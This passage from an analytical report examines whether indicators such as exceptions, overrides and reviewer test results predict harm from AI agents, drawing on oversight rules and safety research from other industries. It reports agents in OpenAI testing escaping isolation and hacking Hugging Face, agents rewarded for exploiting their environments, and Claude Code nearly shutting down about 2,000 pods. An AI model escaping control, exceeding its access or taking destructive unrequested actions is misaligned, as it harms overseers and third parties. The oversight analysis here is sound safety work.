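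A firm that runs enough planted tests could also stop recording how long each person takes to review requests, since those times are weaker evidence than the tests. It could instead measure working conditions, such as requests per hour and session length, to see whether it is asking too much of people.

If the firm does keep individual results, it can promise not to use them for pay or discipline. The promise is more believable if the owner of the indicators holds the names, line managers can't see them, and the firm deletes them after a few months. The firm should also say beforehand what would make it look at an individual's results, such as missing nearly every test over half a year. These steps don't fully remove the objection, because a developer who approves commands from her own agent may never have agreed to be a reviewer, whereas an airport screener takes a job in which testing is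 routine.

### What laws and official guidance ask for

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that a person can monitor them, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. Article 26 requires organizations that deploy such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to retain the logs they control for at least six months.

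Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

An ordinary coding agent will usually fall outside the Act's high-risk class. But that class includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers, so an AI system that judges reviewers' attentiveness could fall within it. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for detecting slow drift. A firm that wants to compare this year's permissions with last year's has to keep its records for longer.

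Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* comes closer to addressing organizational drift. Published by IMDA, the government's media and technology regulator, it advises organizations to require human approval at significant points, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recommends regular audits to check that human oversight "remains effective over time." A monthly catch rate from planted tests would be one way to check this. The framework also calls for a clear division of responsibilities among staff and with outside vendors, which would include deciding who reviews a vendor's changes to default settings.

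Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, describes automation bias in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* as over-trusting a system that "has performed reliably in the past". Much organizational drift comes from the same reasoning about past performance.

The framework is non-binding guidance. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reported on 7 October that the government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks for increasingly autonomous agents. A week later, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), IMDA announced a guide to testing agentic systems and an accreditation scheme for firms that test AI. Accredited firms could make independent checks easier to buy, but a company worried about drift would need them to test its reviewers and permissions as well as its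 agents.

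## Checking whether the indicators predict harm

A firm's indicators may be unrelated to later harm even if the firm calculates them correctly, sets sensible alarm limits and stops anyone gaming the figures. The safety researcher Kathryn Mearns has argued that a leading indicator should show a reliable link to a later outcome. Researchers in other industries have looked for such links, with mixed results, and there is much less evidence for AI agents.

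### What a test of prediction requires

Suppose a company has 50 teams running agents, and the teams with the most exceptions also had the most incidents last year. The exceptions may have come after the incidents, for example because a team that lost data got emergency access to restore it. To test whether the indicator predicts harm, the company has to measure the indicator first and the harm afterwards.

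The check also needs enough harmful incidents. If the 50 teams had only three incidents in total, and two were in the half with more exceptions, chance alone would put at least two in that half 50% of the time.

Finally, the company has to rule out other explanations. Busy teams may have more exceptions and more incidents because their agents do more, which the company can check by dividing both by the number of actions. Some teams are always riskier, perhaps because they work on fragile systems, and this is harder to deal with. An indicator that picks out those teams predicts harm but doesn't detect drift. To tell whether an indicator detects drift, the company needs to know whether a team becomes more likely to have an incident after its own indicator gets worse.

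### Leaks and fires

Two studies tested whether surveys of safety climate, meaning how employees think their workplace handles safety, predict leaks and fires. *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (Kongsvik, Johnsen and Sklet, 2011), a Norwegian study, compared 2,188 workers' answers with the number of oil and gas leaks on 28 offshore installations. Such leaks can start major accidents, so they are close to the harm that companies fear. Installations with worse scores had more leaks over the next 12 months, and the scores explained more of the variation in leaks than technical indicators did.

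However, installations with more leaks in the 12 months before the survey also had worse scores, so workers may partly have been describing what had already happened. If the same installations leak more every year, the previous year's leak count might have predicted the next year's as well as the survey scores did.

*Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) reports a similar test at a multinational manufacturer that handled hazardous chemicals. In 2007, 7,728 employees at 62 sites rated 12 statements about safety. The researchers compared each site's average ratings with its environmental releases, fires and explosions, and property damage in the year before and the year after. Sites where employees rated routine housekeeping highly had fewer releases and fewer small fires the following year. The strongest correlations were −0.42 for releases and −0.44 for fires, where 0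 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Sites where employees said safety problems were fixed promptly also had fewer of both.

These results are less impressive when considered with the rest of the correlations. The researchers divided three kinds of later incident into four levels of severity, which gave 12 outcomes, and correlated each with 12 statements, for 144 correlations in total. About seven would be statistically significant by chance alone, and five were. All five were in the expected direction, and the strongest are harder to attribute to chance. But the paper describes no adjustment for the size of each site, and a large site could have more incidents just because more happens there.

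The survey statement closest to overrides was about whether the site had systems to prevent improper bypassing. Its correlations with later incidents ranged from −0.02 to 0.17, too weak to be useful for prediction. (The paper's text reports a sizable link with property damage, but the table shows none.) Sites where employees thought leading indicators were well monitored had no fewer incidents either. Counting actual bypasses might predict incidents better than surveying employees' opinions about them.

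The study covers the right hazard but leaves out major accidents, because the company's most serious incidents, such as those causing property damage above $150,000, were too rare to analyse.

### Injuries and deaths

Other tests use injuries as the outcome, which makes them less relevant to catastrophic failures. Salas and Hallowell (2016), in *Predictive Validity of Safety Leading Indicators*, used data on 261 oil and gas contractors to build formulas that predict injury rates. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.73 for recordable injury rates and 0.53 for injury severity. Squaring these figures suggests that the formulas accounted for about 53% of the variation in injury rates and 28% of the variation in severity. The formulas also fitted a new set of contractor data well, so they are less likely to reflect only quirks in the original data.

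Hallowell later co-wrote the study that concluded injury rates are almost entirely random. Both findings could be right if lasting differences between contractors are easier to predict than changes within one company. A formula could then rank contractors well without detecting that one of them is getting worse.

In *Lagging or leading?*, Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020) at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health tested whether lagging indicators can also be leading ones. Using data on 24,910 American mines from 2006 to 2017, they examined whether a mine's injuries and near misses in one year predicted a death there in the next, adjusting for hours worked. Each extra near miss raised the odds of a death the following year by 3%. Each extra injury raised them by 2% if it led to lost or restricted workdays and by 4% if it didn't. Permanently disabling injuries had no detectable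 effect.

The link is weak. If a mine has a 1 in 500 chance of a death in a given year, ten more near misses the year before would raise it to about 1 in 370. Researchers can detect that difference across thousands of mines, but the manager of one mine would never notice it. Smaller studies have found no link. *Monitoring major accident risk in offshore oil and gas activities* (Thorsen and Njå, 2014) describes a comparison of some of the world's largest oil and gas companies, in which those with the lowest injury rates did not have the lowest death rates.

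The mine models adjusted for hours but not for the type of mine. Almost half the sites were sand and gravel mines, and 18% were coal mines. If coal mines have more injuries and more deaths every year, injuries will predict deaths even if no mine becomes more dangerous. The fatal years also mostly involved individual accidents rather than disasters such as the one at Upper Big Branch, which killed 29 miners in 2010. Of the 413 cases in which a mine had a fatal year, 392 involved a single death.

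Harm can also change the indicators. In the year after a death, mines reported 67% more near misses, perhaps because people had become more willing to report them. Yorio and colleagues also describe a study by Lingard and colleagues that followed one infrastructure project for five years. Safety meetings, observations and audit results predicted later injury rates, but injury rates also predicted how many meetings and audits the project later held. An incident involving an agent might likewise lead a firm to tighten its reviews for a few months. A chart covering only those months could make strict reviews look like a sign of danger.

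### How strong the evidence is overall

*Scoping Review of the Effectiveness of Leading Indicators for Improving Safety Outcomes* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic survey of this research. It covers 48 studies published since 2010 that compared leading indicators with safety outcomes. All but one reported some benefit, but the reviewers accepted the evidence in only 27. They judged seven studies to be at low risk of bias and 14 at high risk.

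Seventeen of the studies measured the indicator and the harm at the same time, so they couldn't test whether one predicts the other. Another 15 examined a new guideline, tool or process, and all of them reported an association with better outcomes, though only three reported whether it was statistically significant. Uniformly positive results are a reason for suspicion, because companies have little incentive to publish safety programmes that failed.

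None of the 48 studies was a controlled experiment, and their methods differed too much for the reviewers to combine the results. The reviewers concluded that there is only weak evidence that leading indicators cause improvements. They suggest that, for now, an organization may gain most by designing indicators for its own main controls and testing them there.

### Exceptions as a predictor

Exceptions are a popular indicator, but the case for them rests mainly on expert judgement. Thorsen and Njå recommend counting dispensations on systems that carry oil and gas as one of 16 indicators for offshore installations. They chose the 16 by interviewing 12 managers and technical staff, reading accident investigations and earlier research, and scoring 31 candidates on qualities such as reliability. They didn't test whether installations with more dispensations later had more leaks. The CSB made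 a similar recommendation after the Macondo blowout, based on hindsight.

Thorsen and Njå also read six randomly chosen investigations of the company's most serious leaks. They found that none of the company's existing indicators could have captured the changes in risk behind the leaks. The causes included poor planning and inexperience with the particular installation, neither of which the company measured. For two of the leaks, the maintenance and equipment-test figures looked good, and the safety equipment did work, but those figures reflected the company's ability to contain a leak rather than its risk of having one.

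A firm could make the same mistake by treating a successful backup test as evidence that its agents won't delete anything.

### Overridden drug alerts and harm to patients

Hospitals can check what happened to a patient after a particular override. Five of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed did this, and all five found more adverse drug events (injuries caused by medicines) after overrides that reviewers considered inappropriate.

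One of the five studies covered six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston between July 2016 and April 2017. Pharmacists used written criteria to judge whether 2,448 overrides were appropriate, and patients received the drug in 1,636 of them. Reviewers who didn't know the pharmacists' verdicts then looked for harm and found 16.5 possible or definite adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

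The study judged harm separately from the override, which many studies of indicators don't do. But it found only 56 adverse events, and 52 of them were merely possible. The definitions may also explain part of the link between bad overrides and harm. The pharmacists' criteria included the patient's earlier QTc, a measure of heart rhythm, and the reviewers counted a QTc above 500 milliseconds as an adverse event. A patient already close to that level was therefore more likely to have both an override judged bad and an adverse event recorded.

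The rates imply that only about 13 of the 56 events followed inappropriate overrides. The other 43 or so followed appropriate ones, which were far more common. The hospital could have avoided at most about a quarter of the events by preventing every inappropriate override.

Harm was even rarer in earlier research. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarizes a study that identified seven adverse events among more than 47,000 overridden alerts. Wong, Rehr and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides*, noted that data linking overrides to harm were still scarce.

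These studies link harm to the quality of individual decisions. They don't show that harm to patients increases after a hospital's override rate rises. For a firm that runs agents, they support reading a sample of overrides more strongly than they support plotting the total.

### What is known about agents

Research on agents has mostly measured how widely people have loosened controls. UpGuard counted broad allow-rules, Stein counted downloads of tools that can take action, and Anthropic counted sessions that start with permission checks bypassed. None of them tested whether teams with looser settings later had more serious incidents.

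He and colleagues came closer to testing whether the indicators predict harm, because they followed one software company while human review of its code declined. However, the share of code changes later reversed is a weak measure of harm. These studies therefore do not establish whether more exceptions, wider permissions or faster reviews predict harm from agents.

Anthropic's comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions measured harm, and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions dated from May and June 2026 and came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a severity of at least 7, such as deleting rows from a live database.

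This compares two controls, and doesn't test a trend. Anthropic recorded the control and the harm in the same session, and didn't follow any team to see whether harm increased after its practices changed. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. In the invented example below, they match Anthropic's, but auto mode has more harmful sessions overall:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
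| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |

Anthropic's other tests also favour auto mode, so the real numbers may be very different. If the comparison is right, it counts against one simple indicator of drift, the share of actions that a person approves. That share falls when a classifier replaces manual approval, but serious harm could fall too.

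### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

Investigators can also start from a serious incident and look for earlier signs. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

The technical report that OpenAI published afterwards lists several warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. The staff on call traced it to a test of the agents' hacking ability and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, another alert led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took that service offline and made fixes,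 then resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

These were separate events, each serious enough to investigate, but they don't show an indicator rising from a baseline. The decision on 27 June is the most relevant to organizational drift. If staff had let tests continue after two of ten such alerts in April and nine of ten in June, that would suggest they had become more tolerant. But if they had always let nine of ten continue, the decision would have been typical, and possibly just as mistaken. One decision isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

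Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes something closer to a trend. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when intended tools were missing or broken, and some received rewards for succeeding this way. This was a change in the models' behaviour, not in the limits OpenAI set, though it would have made those limits more important. A company could track this behaviour by counting unauthorized attempts per 1,000 runs.

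The outside analysis of the incident covered too short a period to reveal a gradual change. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June.

Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing. The article includes no earlier measurements from either company, so it offers no evidence about whether any indicator changed before the hacking.

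### A study a large deployer could run now

A company with hundreds of teams running agents could test its indicators on records it already has. It should choose one main indicator before looking at the outcomes, such as the share of irreversible actions that no person reviewed. Testing 15 unrelated indicators instead would create a 54% chance that at least one would seem to predict harm by luck.

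The main obstacle is having too few harmful events. Suppose each team's indicator is worse than its own baseline half the time, and harm is twice as common during those periods. A company would need about 70 harmful events for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take 140 years at one event every two years. If harm were only 50% more common, the company would need nearly 200 events.

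A company with 400 teams could collect enough cases much sooner by including serious near misses. If each team had an incident or serious near miss once every ten years on average, the company would have about 80 in two years. In one near miss that Anthropic describes from its own staff's use of Claude Code, a classifier stopped Claude from shutting down processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running software). Claude had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress.

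The company has to find these events the same way for every team. A team that reviews more actions will find more near misses, which could make careful teams look dangerous. The company could reduce this problem by running one classifier over every team's stored logs and by checking outage reports and requests to restore backups. As in the Boston study, the people who judge the harm shouldn't know the indicator's value.

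For each team, the company would compare the indicator over three months with harm over the next three. It would adjust for the number of agent actions, the sensitive systems the agents can reach, the model version, the permission mode and the team's earlier incidents. It should also compare each team with itself over time, so that the result doesn't just reflect some teams always being riskier than others.

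An organization could develop its prediction method on the first year's data and test it on the second year's. Suppose there are 40 harmful events in the second year, and the method identifies 40 teams as most at risk. The same number of teams picked at random would have about four of the events. If the identified teams have 12, the method is useful, even though it missed 28 events and at least 28 of those teams had none. But if the teams identified by a forecast based only on past incidents and the number of actions have 11, the indicator adds almost nothing.

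Acting on an indicator can spoil the test of whether it predicts harm. If managers restrict a team's agents whenever its indicator gets worse, the expected harm may never happen, and a good indicator will seem useless. The company should therefore start by testing the indicator on records from before managers acted on it, and log every later response.

Even if an indicator predicts harm, improving it may not reduce harm. To test whether it does, the company could draw lots to decide which 200 teams get a 90-day expiry date on permissions now and which get it six months later. Because the draw is random, lasting differences between the teams are unlikely to explain a large gap in harm. No team has to loosen its controls for this test.

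With 40 events a year, however, six months would produce only about 20. Chance would be an unlikely explanation only if the teams with expiry dates accounted for five or fewer of them. The company could also take a fixed list of dangerous commands and count how many each team's settings allow. That would give a quick answer, but only about permissions, not harm. To detect a moderate effect on harm, several companies would probably have to run the same trial and combine their results. They would first need common definitions of the indicators and the harm, which Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues found lacking in older industries too.
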